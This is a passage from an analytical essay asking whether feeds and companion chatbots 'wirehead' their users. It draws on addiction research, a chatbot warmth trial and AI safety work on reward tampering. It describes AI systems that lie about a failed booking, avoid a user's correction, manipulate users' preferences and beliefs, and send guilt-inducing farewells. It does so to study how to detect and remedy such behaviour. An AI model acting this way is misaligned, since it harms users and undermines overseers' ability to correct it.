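Anyone who claims that a viewer's rewards have gone wrong has to choose a standard for judging them, because nobody designed her. With a feed, the designers can say what they wanted the reward to measure.

One candidate is biological function. Reward systems presumably evolved because they led animals to things like food, mates and allies. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* quotes an account of addiction on which drugs produce "a false signal of a fitness benefit". By this standard, the feed gave the viewer a false signal from the first restored knife it showed her, because the knife brought her no food, mate or ally. But a novel or a televised football match would also give her a false signal. The standard is also a poor guide to harm. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, distinguishes a system that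 is not working as intended from one whose effects a society wants to change. Synaesthesia, in which people may see colours when they hear sounds, is a dysfunction that harms nobody, while tribal wars are extremely harmful but probably reflect ordinary human evolution.

A second candidate is the person's considered preferences, meaning what she would want on reflection. Many people seem to use social media in ways that depart from these preferences. Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, surveyed 411 people aged 18 to 30, and 60.8% believed they used social media too much.

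Regret of this kind can arise without any interference, however. Redish explains that people and other animals discount delayed rewards roughly according to

$$V = \frac{r}{1 + kd}$$

where $r$ is the size of the reward, $d$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience. Suppose an hour of clips at 11 p.m. is worth 4 to the viewer, feeling rested at 7 the next morning is worth 10, and $k$ is 0.5 per hour. At 8 a.m., the clips are 15 hours away and worth 0.47, while feeling rested is 23 hours away and worth 0.8, so she plans an early night. At 11 p.m., the clips are worth 4 and feeling rested is worth only 2, so she watches. She will break her plan every night, even though nobody has touched her reward process.

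The remaining candidate is wellbeing, or how well her life is going. Researchers can try to measure this with questionnaires on topics such as mood and loneliness, but the answer depends partly on what wellbeing is. If it consists of pleasure alone, a pleasant hour with the feed always adds to it, though the hour may displace something better.

Two people might both watch a feed for seventy minutes a day. One loves it and would change nothing, but she has stopped seeing her friends and grown lonely. The other wishes she watched less, but her sleep, mood and friendships are as good as ever.

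| What the reward is supposed to track | The contented but lonely viewer | The regretful but healthy viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Biological function | Separated | Separated |
| Considered preferences | Not separated | Separated |
| Wellbeing | Separated | Not separated |

People who accuse a feed of wireheading its users are usually complaining on the users' behalf, so they need to judge the feed by the users' considered preferences or wellbeing. Biological function helps explain how rewards can go wrong, but anyone who used it as the standard would have to condemn novels as well as feeds.

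### Electrodes

The clearest cases of wireheading involve electrodes in the brain. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner published experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever connected to an electrode. *On the physiology of jouissance* recounts that the rats kept pressing although they received only a brief pulse of current, and Everitt and colleagues write that the rats even forgot to eat and sleep. All three conditions hold because the current trained the rats to press, brought them nothing they needed, and entered the brain without passing through the senses.

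Researchers later let people electrically stimulate their own brains. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) describes a 1963 experiment in which Robert Heath's group at Tulane University placed electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button that switched them on. People, unlike rats, can say how the current feels, and according to Redish, the most reinforcing stimulation in these human studies was not always the most pleasant.

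"Reward" can therefore mean either whatever makes a person repeat an action or whatever she enjoys. Many people picture a wirehead as lost in bliss, assuming that the two are the same.

No feed or chatbot stimulates the brain directly. The user takes in clips and messages through her senses and has to interpret them before they can please her.

### A surprise that learning cannot cancel

Drugs come closer to the electrode because they change the brain's chemistry directly. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, published in 2004, modelled how this could disrupt learning. Normally, learning stops once a person expects exactly the reward she gets. But cocaine directly raises dopamine, the brain's likely signal for prediction errors, so Redish assumed that part of the error remains however well she predicts the reward. For a single repeated action, the rule becomes

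$$\delta = \max(r - V + D,\; D)$$

where $r$ and $V$ are again the actual and expected reward, and $D$ is the drug's own contribution to the prediction error $\delta$.

In one of Redish's simulations, $r$ is 1 and $D$ is 0.025. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and she starts out expecting nothing. Without the drug's contribution, $V$ climbs towards 1 and levels off. With it, $V$ passes 1 at the seventeenth dose. After that, the error stays at 0.025, so every dose adds 0.005 to $V$, and 200 doses later $V$ has passed 2 although the reward is still 1. If the drug only made the reward slightly better, raising $r$ to 1.025, $V$ would level off at 1.025.

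The person in the model will still choose a large enough alternative over the drug, but the longer she has used the drug, the larger the alternative has to be. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit. He found similar behaviour in a version of the model in which dopamine loses some of its effect with every dose, which keeps the values finite.

If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then comes on together with the tone, the animal learns little about the light because the food no longer surprises it. The model predicts that if the reward is cocaine, the animal will learn about the light too. *Disordered gambling*, a review of research on behavioural addiction, reports that recordings from animals taking cocaine support the idea that the dopamine response persists after learning, but that results from tests in people are less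 clear.

Nobody has shown that a feed or chatbot produces a reward prediction error that learning cannot cancel. Users learn to expect enjoyable clips as they would any other reward, even when the clips are unpredictable. If an enjoyable clip counts as 1 and a viewer finds one on half of her checks, then once she has learned to expect 0.5, her errors are +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero. Someone who learns twice as fast from good surprises as from bad ones would end up expecting about two-thirds, which is too high but doesn't keep rising.

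*Disordered gambling* points out that in Redish's model, drugs can cause addiction in a way that natural behaviours can't. But some people gamble compulsively without taking any drug, so there is probably another route to addiction.

### Habit

Habit is one of the mechanisms considered here with the best evidence from a real platform. Turner and colleagues found signs of it in the timing of people's tweets, but detected no relation to wellbeing. Habit fits the definition of wireheading poorly, because wireheading requires reward to stop tracking what it should, whereas habit separates behaviour from reward. A viewer who opens the app on the train out of habit receives no false signal that it was worth opening.

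In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) also doubt that habit explains addiction. They retell an old story about a man who recommends apples to a visitor as a way to avoid smoking, until the visitor points out that the man himself is smoking. This kind of habit takes over when attention lapses, and it isn't compulsive. People addicted to drugs, by contrast, often have to improvise to find the money and a seller, which they couldn't do by following a fixed routine.

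### Wanting and liking

Robinson and Berridge explain addiction by distinguishing "wanting" from liking. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts on someone. It can be unconscious, and it differs from a considered wish. Liking is the pleasure of having the reward. They theorize that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system over-responsive in vulnerable people, which increases "wanting" but not liking.

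Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never sought food or drink, yet their faces still showed normal pleasure when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. In another experiment, researchers stimulated rats' amygdalas whenever the rats encountered a rod that gave painful shocks. The rats kept coming back to touch the rod, and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

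In people, wanting and liking usually diverge less completely. A ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. Robinson and Berridge stress that liking does not have to fall. People may also be unaware of what draws them. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too small to feel or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

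This is a more promising mechanism for products than Redish's, because Robinson and Berridge now think that some people may develop the same over-responsiveness through gambling, food or sex. They also report that rats are more attracted to a signal that is followed by a reward half of the time than to one that is always followed by a reward. Something similar might explain the appeal of a notification badge that only sometimes means good news. Up to 45% of patients who take certain Parkinson's drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, which can become compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use, but in those patients the medicine caused the change.

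Wadsley and Ihssen looked for the distinction in ordinary users by asking how much they enjoyed social media and how strongly they felt urges to use it. Enjoyment explained 6% of the variation in how often people checked their accounts, and adding urges explained another 12.9%. The figures for a questionnaire on problematic use were similar. But enjoyment predicted time spent on social media slightly better than urges did. If this pattern holds more widely, a company that optimizes for the number of visits may select for "wanting" more than one that optimizes for time spent.

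Because Wadsley and Ihssen surveyed people only once, their results cannot show whether social media created the urges or attracted people who were prone to them. The experiment with cocaine users also suggests that questionnaires can miss some "wanting".

### A month with a warmer chatbot

Researchers have to assign people to a product at random and follow them to find out whether it can cause wanting and liking to diverge. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,028 adults in the UK and five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The versions differed in how strongly they behaved as if they were seeking a relationship with the user. The warmest joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest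 were formal and impersonal.

The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they multiplied by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and added to the model's internal activity. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy. The multiplier stayed the same throughout, so the chatbot did not learn to become warmer when people responded well.

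| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | The two warm versions compared with the two cold ones | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher | Fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
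| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher at the end | Not measured weekly |

Appeal and attachment were greatest at a warmth dose of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models, and the median model from 2025 corresponded to a dose of 0.28.

On average, people enjoyed the warm versions less over time but grew sadder to leave them. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting increasing while liking declined. That is reasonable, but sadness at the end of a week's conversations is not quite what Robinson and Berridge mean by "wanting". Participants were paid and followed a timetable, so they could not show increased wanting by opening the chatbot more often. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when they were about to lose access.

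At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Although saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, 44% did so. In a parallel study, people who had talked to a chatbot only once were much less likely to say goodbye. But participants with warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than those with cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by the direction in which their feelings changed. In 23% of them, sadness at parting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it is below the 28% or so expected if the two changes were unrelated, given that sadness rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%. Liking and sadness therefore tended to rise or fall together in the same person. The warm versions did make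 the pattern more common, by about one additional person in every 23. Compared with people who discussed policy with a cold version, those who discussed emotional matters with a warm version showed the pattern more often, by about one additional person in every 11.

The researchers found that warmth had no discernible effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. Warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

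If the pleasure of company is supposed to track wellbeing, this is evidence that the two separated, at least with a few minutes of use a day over one month. There is also some evidence of interference, because a chatbot that claims experiences of its own gives the user false information about who is keeping her company, much as the fake diamonds in the gridworld gave the agent a false view of the goal area. The deception was incomplete. On average, participants still considered the chatbot more of a tool than a friend, although the warm versions moved their ratings 14 points towards "friend". The evidence is weakest on learning. Participants said they were more likely to seek out AI companions, but the trial did not test whether they had learned to do so from the pleasure of the conversations.

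### Acting on someone else's reward

In the standard AI case, the agent that tampers with its reward also receives the extra reward, as the robot does when it steps on the rock square and collects extra points. When a product trains a person, the company acts on the person's reward process and may be the only one to gain. The person may even end up with less reward than before, like the participants whom Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' program steered into earning less money.

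Wireheading means obtaining reward, so the word is awkward for a user who keeps opening an app she no longer enjoys. If her reward is enjoyment, she gets none, which is almost the opposite of wireheading. The word fits better if her reward is whatever signal makes her return, because that signal is still strong although nothing good comes of it. Anyone who applies the term to products therefore has to say which kind of reward they mean and what it should track.

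The involvement of a second party is a weaker objection to calling this wireheading than it seems. In the best-known example of wireheading, Olds and Milner's rats only pressed a lever. The experimenters implanted the electrodes and connected the lever, so a definition that required the agent to set up the shortcut would exclude that example.

A second party raises questions about responsibility that do not arise for an agent acting alone. Koivuniemi and Otto propose that doctors or researchers who stimulate a patient's brain commit "mind control" if they change the patient's behaviour, do so without consent, and intend the change. The change need not be against the patient's will, but accidents and side effects do not count. In one case they discuss, researchers stimulated the brain of a patient with epilepsy, who unexpectedly became cheerful and burst into song. Koivuniemi and Otto excuse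 the first stimulation as an accident but not the later ones, because by then the researchers knew what would happen.

They wrote these criteria for electrodes, but the reasoning about intent also applies to products. A team might add a notification to announce messages and later find that it makes some users check compulsively. If the team keeps it because every check counts as engagement, it can no longer call the checking a side effect, whether or not it amounts to wireheading.

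A better reason not to call most feeds wireheading is that we lack evidence that they interfere with anyone's reward process. The viewer who watches clips of restored knives is getting real clips, and she may simply like them more than is good for her. Unless researchers show that the feed has changed how strongly such clips draw her, or that it misleads her about what she is getting, her case is more like eating a doughnut than having her brain stimulated by an electrode. The term fits a companion chatbot better if it falsely tells its user that it missed her, because she gets a sign of friendship when there is no friend.

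## How to tell which process is at work

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot learns to tell them that it missed them. One user finds this touching. She used to open the app in two of her twenty idle moments a day, and now she opens it in five. Her own reward learning has changed her behaviour, and the change more than doubles the number of conversations that supply the chatbot's reward. The company also collects more examples in which the message came before a long conversation, so the next round of training will probably strengthen it. (The numbers are invented.)

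Training a person can also make her a less reliable source of reward. Someone who opens an app out of habit will open it even if the last conversation was bad. If the company treats her visits as a sign of satisfaction, the observed reward drifts from the intended one, even though nothing has misled her.

The two processes can also involve different people. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking systems reward some messages, so people who post learn which ones spread, and this gradually changes what everyone else gets to read. The people who post are the trained learners, while much of the feed's reward comes from people who only read.

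### A model in which the person changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, offer a model that can hold both processes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores everything the system does. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, $\theta$, for the person's cognitive state, and let the system's actions change it. A single transition function,

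$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the system's action. The person's current cognitive state determines the reward for each step. A system that maximizes the total over $H$ steps, its horizon, therefore maximizes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly do this, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

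Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step, the system can show him a conspiracy theory or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob hates conspiracy theories, so he scores being shown one at −100 and doing nothing at 10. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step. In that state, he scores being shown another at +100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

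A system that always shows Bob conspiracy theories loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, for a total of

$$-100 + 100(H - 1) = 100H - 200$$

A system that leaves him alone collects $10H$.

| Horizon (steps) | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The totals are equal at a horizon of about 2.2 steps, and mixing the two actions never yields more than the better one. So the system leaves Bob alone if its horizon is one or two steps, but converts him at once and keeps him converted if it is three or more.

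Whether this is good for Bob depends on whether we use his original standards, by which ten steps of conspiracy theories are worth −1,000, or his later ones, by which they are worth +1,000. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers aren't enough to decide this, because they fit a very different case equally well. Diana is slumped on the couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once it has nudged her into exercising, she is glad and wants it to continue. The rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, but many people would approve of the nudge.

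### One symbol for beliefs, moods and preferences

The model also doesn't specify how Bob changed. Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ include anything internal to a person that affects how she evaluates what the system does, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. They do this for a practical reason: methods that learn a reward function from people's feedback pick up passing moods, mistakes and appetites along with lasting preferences, and nobody has a reliable way to separate them.

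Bob could have become a conspiracy theorist in several ways. The first video might have convinced him of something false. It might have frightened him and made him want to know more. Or he might have enjoyed the thrill of discovering a secret and learned to come back for it. He learned from reward only in the last case, but all of these can end in the same $\theta$ and earn the system the same 100 points per step.

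The model can represent reward learning if the modeler specifies it in the transition function. For example, $\theta$ can include $V$, a woman's expected reward from checking an app, and the transition function can raise $V$ after each pleasant surprise. A different transition function could change her mood suddenly. The system's incentive depends on the state she ends up in and how much reward she then supplies, so it can be the same in both cases.

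Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples is close to training but isn't reward learning. In a cooking game, a person makes soup with a robot and comes to like whichever job she does. Let $\theta$ be her preference for delivering onions over delivering plates, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each onion she delivers moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, so if she starts at 0, preferring plates, she goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. A soup needs three onions but only one plate, so she has more deliveries to enjoy if she prefers onions. A robot that maximizes her enjoyment therefore has an incentive to block the plates until she gives up and carries onions. The robot changes her taste by changing her behaviour, but each onion delivery shifts her taste whether or not it was rewarding.

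Showing that a product influenced people requires a baseline, because people's tastes drift anyway. Carroll and colleagues use inaction as the baseline, so a policy influences a person if her cognitive state develops differently under it than it would have if the system had always done nothing. This definition deliberately includes side effects, so a feed that picked clips at random would count as influencing its viewers if the clips changed them.

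To tell which process is at work, a researcher must also find out whether the product behaves as it does because influencing people raised its reward, and whether people changed because of rewards the product controlled.

### Stop the product's learning

Engineers can freeze a product so that it keeps its current rules for choosing clips or replies but stops updating them. If people who start using the frozen product still form a habit, its rewards are enough to train them without further updates. If the habit forms only while the product keeps updating, the product's learning is part of the cause.

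However, a frozen product may have learned its tactics before it was frozen. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had finished training by the time it polarized simulated users it had not encountered before. *Discovering Agents* gives the more general example of a thermostat. If somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat. The paper counts a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour in response to a change in what its actions do. By that definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is. The same applies to a trained policy that no longer updates.

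A slot machine manufacturer might try twenty payout schedules in a casino and keep the one that earned the most. The resulting machine learns nothing, but the manufacturer chose its schedule based on how players responded. Freezing a product can therefore show that people keep learning when the product no longer adapts, but finding out where its tactics came from requires looking at its history.

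### Replace returning users with new ones

Some tactics lose reward at first and recover it later from the same person. If a new Bob, still in his natural state, arrived at every step, conspiracy theories would earn −100 every time, whatever the horizon. A false booking confirmation earns reward within a single conversation, so it would still work if every user were new.

Krueger and colleagues apply a similar principle by rotating learners among copies of an environment. In their small game, rotation passed the benefit of cooperating to the next agent to arrive, so cooperators no longer outscored their rivals. But with ten learners and a comparison after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

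Rotated users have already used other copies of the system, though. If every copy shows conspiracy theories, each one receives users like Bob whom the others have already converted, and it collects 100 points from the start. A cleaner test needs people who have never used any version of the product.

If a tactic works on existing users but not on new ones, its effect must depend on something that builds up in a person over time. This could be a habit learned from reward, a changed opinion (as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation), or growing trust.

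### Let somebody else judge

A company could also retrain the product on the verdicts of a judge whom the product cannot influence, and see whether the tactic disappears. The judge must have better information than the user and be able to see that the booking tool failed, because someone who reads only the conversation will believe the lie too.

Williams and colleagues did something weaker when they had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. Users' ratings still supplied the reward for the remaining conversations, so the chatbot could still be rewarded for influencing users in ways the second model missed. That may help explain why the chatbot turned to subtler tactics.

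Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, in *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, apply the idea to companionship. They simulate a person whose loneliness drifts over time and for whom repeated short-term comfort adds to cumulative harm, then compare agents trained on engagement with agents trained on long-term wellbeing. The engagement-trained agents favoured immediate relief and left the underlying loneliness no better. The researchers built the simulation so that repeated comfort is harmful, so the result shows what training on engagement would favour if that were true of people.

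A tactic can also disappear under an independent judge even if it never changed any users. Some users liked flattery before they ever used the chatbot. A judge that didn't reward flattery would stop it, but that would show only that the flattery depended on the users' approval.

### Retrain the product where it cannot change people

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition deals with exactly this problem. Let $\pi$ be the policy that a recommender has learned. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that the same learning process would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on the user's later preferences. The recommender exploits user tampering if and only if there is some state $s$ in which

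$$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s)$$

They distinguish this from user tampering being "learnable", which means only that the recommender could gain by influencing the user's interests, though it may never learn how.

In Bob's case, a system trained in the second world would lose 100 points every time it showed him a conspiracy theory, so $\pi'$ leaves him alone. A system with a horizon of ten converts him in the real world, so it exploits user tampering. A system with a horizon of two leaves him alone in both worlds, so it doesn't. The flattering chatbot whose users always loved flattery would also learn the same policy in both worlds.

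Taken literally, the definition is too easy to satisfy, because a difference in a single state is enough, and two runs of the same training can differ by luck in some rarely visited state. A researcher would have to repeat the training several times in each world and look for differences larger than those between repeats. Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained their recommender several times in the ordinary simulation, and it consistently learned the polarizing strategy, with small variations.

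The booking chatbot also counts as exploiting user tampering only if "preferences" is read broadly enough to include a false belief about a ticket, not just lasting tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the word interchangeably with opinions, beliefs and interests. On that reading the chatbot qualifies, because lying would gain it nothing if its words could not change what the user believed. A positive result does not imply harm, however. A maths tutor that sets puzzles because they make pupils keener on maths would also test positive, since it would have learned something different if its pupils' interests were fixed.

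Checking whether a product's objective counts future reward can mislead, as an experiment by Krueger and colleagues shows. They gave a Q-learning agent a discount factor of zero, so it considered only its current reward. In three of five runs, it still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so the benefit of cooperating earlier tended to arrive while it was cooperating again, and it wrongly credited the later action.

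This test cannot show how the product changes people. To find out, a researcher could add a third simulated world in which people's preferences can change, but not through reward learning. If the product adopts a tactic only when people can learn from reward, then the product raises its own reward by training them, and the two processes are nested.

### Vary the person's rewards

The previous tests mostly concern the product. To find out whether a person learned from reward, a researcher has to change that person's rewards and keep everything else the same. In the meme experiment, a program did this by randomly varying how many likes people received.

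One could test for reward learning in a feed by pairing viewers. When the first viewer opens the app, it sometimes shows her a clip she loves. Her partner, whom psychologists call a yoked control, gets the same clips at the same moments, as notifications that play automatically whatever the partner does. Only the first viewer can learn that opening the app brings the clips. If only she starts to open the app more often, reward learning is the likely explanation. If both do, familiarity with the clips or a change of mood may be enough to explain the increase.

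### Four products

The table applies the four tests of the product to particular cases. Most entries are predictions, since nobody has run all four tests on any of these products.

| | Slot machine with a fixed schedule | Chatbot that lies to a one-time user | Learning feed | Companion chatbot trained on session length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the product's learning | There is nothing to stop, and players still form habits | The lie continues | Habits and changed tastes last for a while, but the feed stops adapting | Attached users keep returning for a while |
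| Replace returning users with new ones | Each newcomer has to learn before the schedule holds her | The lie still pays | Slow changes in taste or habit stop paying, while instantly gripping clips still pay | Pleas to stay still pay, while slowly built attachment does not |
| Reward the product by an independent judgement | Nothing changes, because the machine receives no reward | The lie disappears if the judge sees the failed booking | Tactics that raise only watch time disappear | Pleas to stay disappear, but warmth may remain if it helps users |
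| Retrain it where it cannot change people | The schedule is the same | Lying gains nothing | The policy differs only if the feed had learned to change people | The policy differs if the chatbot had learned to make users stay |
| Best description | Trained learner | Tampered source | Either or both | Probably both |

The slot machine belongs in the first column only if nobody chose its payout schedule by comparing how much money different schedules made. If the manufacturer did, the manufacturer and the machine together form a product that learned from its players. The one-time user is the clearest case on the other side, because she has no chance to show a habit.

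Both processes are probably at work in the companion chatbot, but this is a guess. A plea to stay can lengthen a session immediately by making the user feel guilty, without teaching her anything. The pleasure of the chatbot's company may also train her to return, but the month-long trial of warmer and colder chatbots did not test this directly.

None of this shows whether the longer sessions are false reward. As with clicks, that depends on whether the company wants session length for its own sake or as a measure of how much the chatbot helps people.

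### What outsiders can test

Tests with new users are the easiest to run from outside a company. They require fresh accounts or volunteers who have never used the product, transcripts of what it does, and a measure of how people respond. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt or metaphors of physically holding the user back. These messages significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population, so they seem to work without months of attachment. But the audit can't show whether the apps learned the messages from users' reactions or somebody wrote them into the instructions.

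Outsiders can also test a chatbot with a scripted user, which requires only access to the chatbot. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests chatbots on extended conversations with a user who is isolated from other people, becomes almost totally dependent and treats the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in their life. Such a test can show whether a chatbot encourages dependence, but not whether the encouragement increases engagement, because a scripted user cannot become more dependent than the script allows.

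Researchers can vary what people receive if they recruit their own participants and follow them for long enough. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against the view that companionship is what forms the habit, and it suggests that a product can build a habit without adapting its conversation to the user. But the two activities differ in too many ways to show which rewards were responsible. A yoked design would need the exact time of every reward and every visit.

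Surveys are cheaper but less informative. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that stronger early engagement predicted stronger later engagement, which was associated with lower wellbeing. We would see this pattern if users had learned from reward, but also if some people were drawn to companions from the start and stayed that way. The results would also be much the same whether or not the chatbot had adapted to its users.

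Only the company can freeze a product's learning, but outsiders can sometimes switch the product off. *The Political effects of X's feed algorithms* (LaStoria, 2026) summarizes a field experiment published in *Nature*. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so researchers could pay volunteers to stay on an assigned feed without the company's cooperation. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

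This is good evidence that a feed can have lasting effects on real people. But the effects lasted partly because the accounts users followed kept supplying similar posts. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone learned to follow activists because doing so was rewarding, or that X's algorithm promoted those accounts because changing people's opinions increased its reward.

Outsiders can collect better data on what a feed responds to. In a study reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), 715 American users of X answered a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. X's algorithm tended to show people posts that conflicted with their values. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, said that such posts provoke relatively rare but strong reactions, and the algorithm learns from these to show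 more of the same.

That describes a feed adapting to its users. To support the tampered-source reading, researchers would also have to follow the same people for months and find that earlier posts had made them quicker to react to later ones. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that after the study the platform cut its recommendations of such posts by an order of magnitude. Anyone who had recorded users' reactions before and after the cut could check whether they became slower to anger again.

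Most outsiders cannot run tests that involve retraining, because they would need the training code, the reward, and records of what users saw and did. They can retrain open models on simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is. Even the company cannot make its real customers immune to influence, so it would have to predict how their interests would have developed without its recommendations, which Kasirzadeh and Evans consider an unsolved problem. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, a company that bases its prediction on her old interests will wrongly attribute the change to the feed.

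A company's records of its own experiments might be more useful than an imperfect retraining. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) argues that companion platforms such as Character.ai earn more from longer sessions and deeper emotional dependence, and so make product decisions that maximize time on the platform. Experiment records could confirm or refute this for a particular feature. They would show which versions of a farewell message the company tried, how long users stayed after each one, and whether it kept the winning version because users stayed longer. If a design team did the learning, these records are likely the most direct evidence available.

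## Which remedies address which process

Suppose a company's companion chatbot kept a guilt-inducing farewell because users stayed longer after reading it. The company could change the chatbot's objective so that it is no longer rewarded for influencing people, or it could change the rewards people get for opening the app. AI safety researchers have worked mostly on objectives, while courts and regulators have mostly targeted users' rewards.

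### Scoring the future with today's reward function

In the gridworld, stepping on the rock square pays because the altered rule scores everything the agent does afterwards. Everitt and colleagues examine a design called current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent scores its plans with the rule in force when it decides. At time $k$, it maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

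where $m$ is the last step. An ordinary agent would score each future state with whatever parameters $\Theta_t$ applied by then. With one diamond and three rocks on the board, an agent that currently loses a point per rock expects −2 per step if it flips the rule and pushes everything in, and 1 per step if it pushes in only the diamond. This removes the direct path from the agent's action through the later parameters to its reward.

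The agent may still have a reason to influence the later parameters, because they will govern its later actions. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a board where the initial rule wrongly rewards rocks and a user corrects the rule if the agent walks past. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. If the agent instead plans as if its present rule will govern all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the rule and the agent gathers diamonds.

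Both agents need a reward function that affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people could read the function, an agent might alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score the world, not itself. The agent that foresees corrections also needs a reward function that carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise it might tamper with the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

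### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Many systems learn their reward function from people, and a designer can try to make the target of that learning independent of the system's actions. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended parameters $\Theta_*$ as an unknown fact and feedback as evidence about it, so a thumbs-up won by flattery has no value in itself. Under assumptions like those above, the agent's only reason to influence feedback is to make it more informative. Such influence is usually welcome, though Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could also learn more by forcefully interrogating its user.

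The agent never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to specify how feedback depends on that reward. If the designer assumes that people press thumbs-up only for good answers, the agent will count flattered users as satisfied.

An agent with a counterfactual reward function maximizes the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. For a user whose tastes changed during a year with a flattering chatbot, the standard could be what she would now prefer after a year with a plain one. The chatbot's actual behaviour then can't affect the standard used to score it. But the agent has to predict how people would have developed in a history that never happened, and it may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made in that history.

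None of this protects the information that the reward function receives. For that problem, Everitt and colleagues discuss computing the reward from the agent's own belief about the world. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its camera can still believe that the goal area is empty, in which case it would earn nothing for the fakes. Similarly, a booking chatbot that has received an error message may represent the booking as failed even if it tells the customer that it succeeded. The designers would have to read that representation correctly, or the chatbot could learn to produce internal states that the reward function misreads.

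### Why recommenders break the assumptions

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that three of these designs do not transfer to recommenders: the agent that foresees corrections, direct learning and counterfactual reward functions. All three assume that the hidden parameters do not affect the next state of the world. In a recommender, the hidden parameters are the user's interests, and they do affect the next state, because the state records what she has clicked on.

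The record is useful because her interests affect her clicks, but that effect also violates the assumption. If a designer removed from the state everything that depended on her interests, the feed could no longer infer that she likes restored knives or learn which recommendations succeed.

This is a good reason not to rely on the original guarantees. But a causal path shows only that an incentive is possible, so the designs may still work in some recommenders. Everitt and colleagues expect their assumptions to hold imperfectly in many settings and recommend judging case by case.

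Kasirzadeh and Evans see more promise in an agent that plans as if its current rule will last. For a recommender, this amounts to the earlier proposal to reward predicted clicks. This approach allows the user's interests to be informative, but the model that predicts her clicks has to be updated to reflect changes in taste that the feed did not cause.

### Shorter horizons

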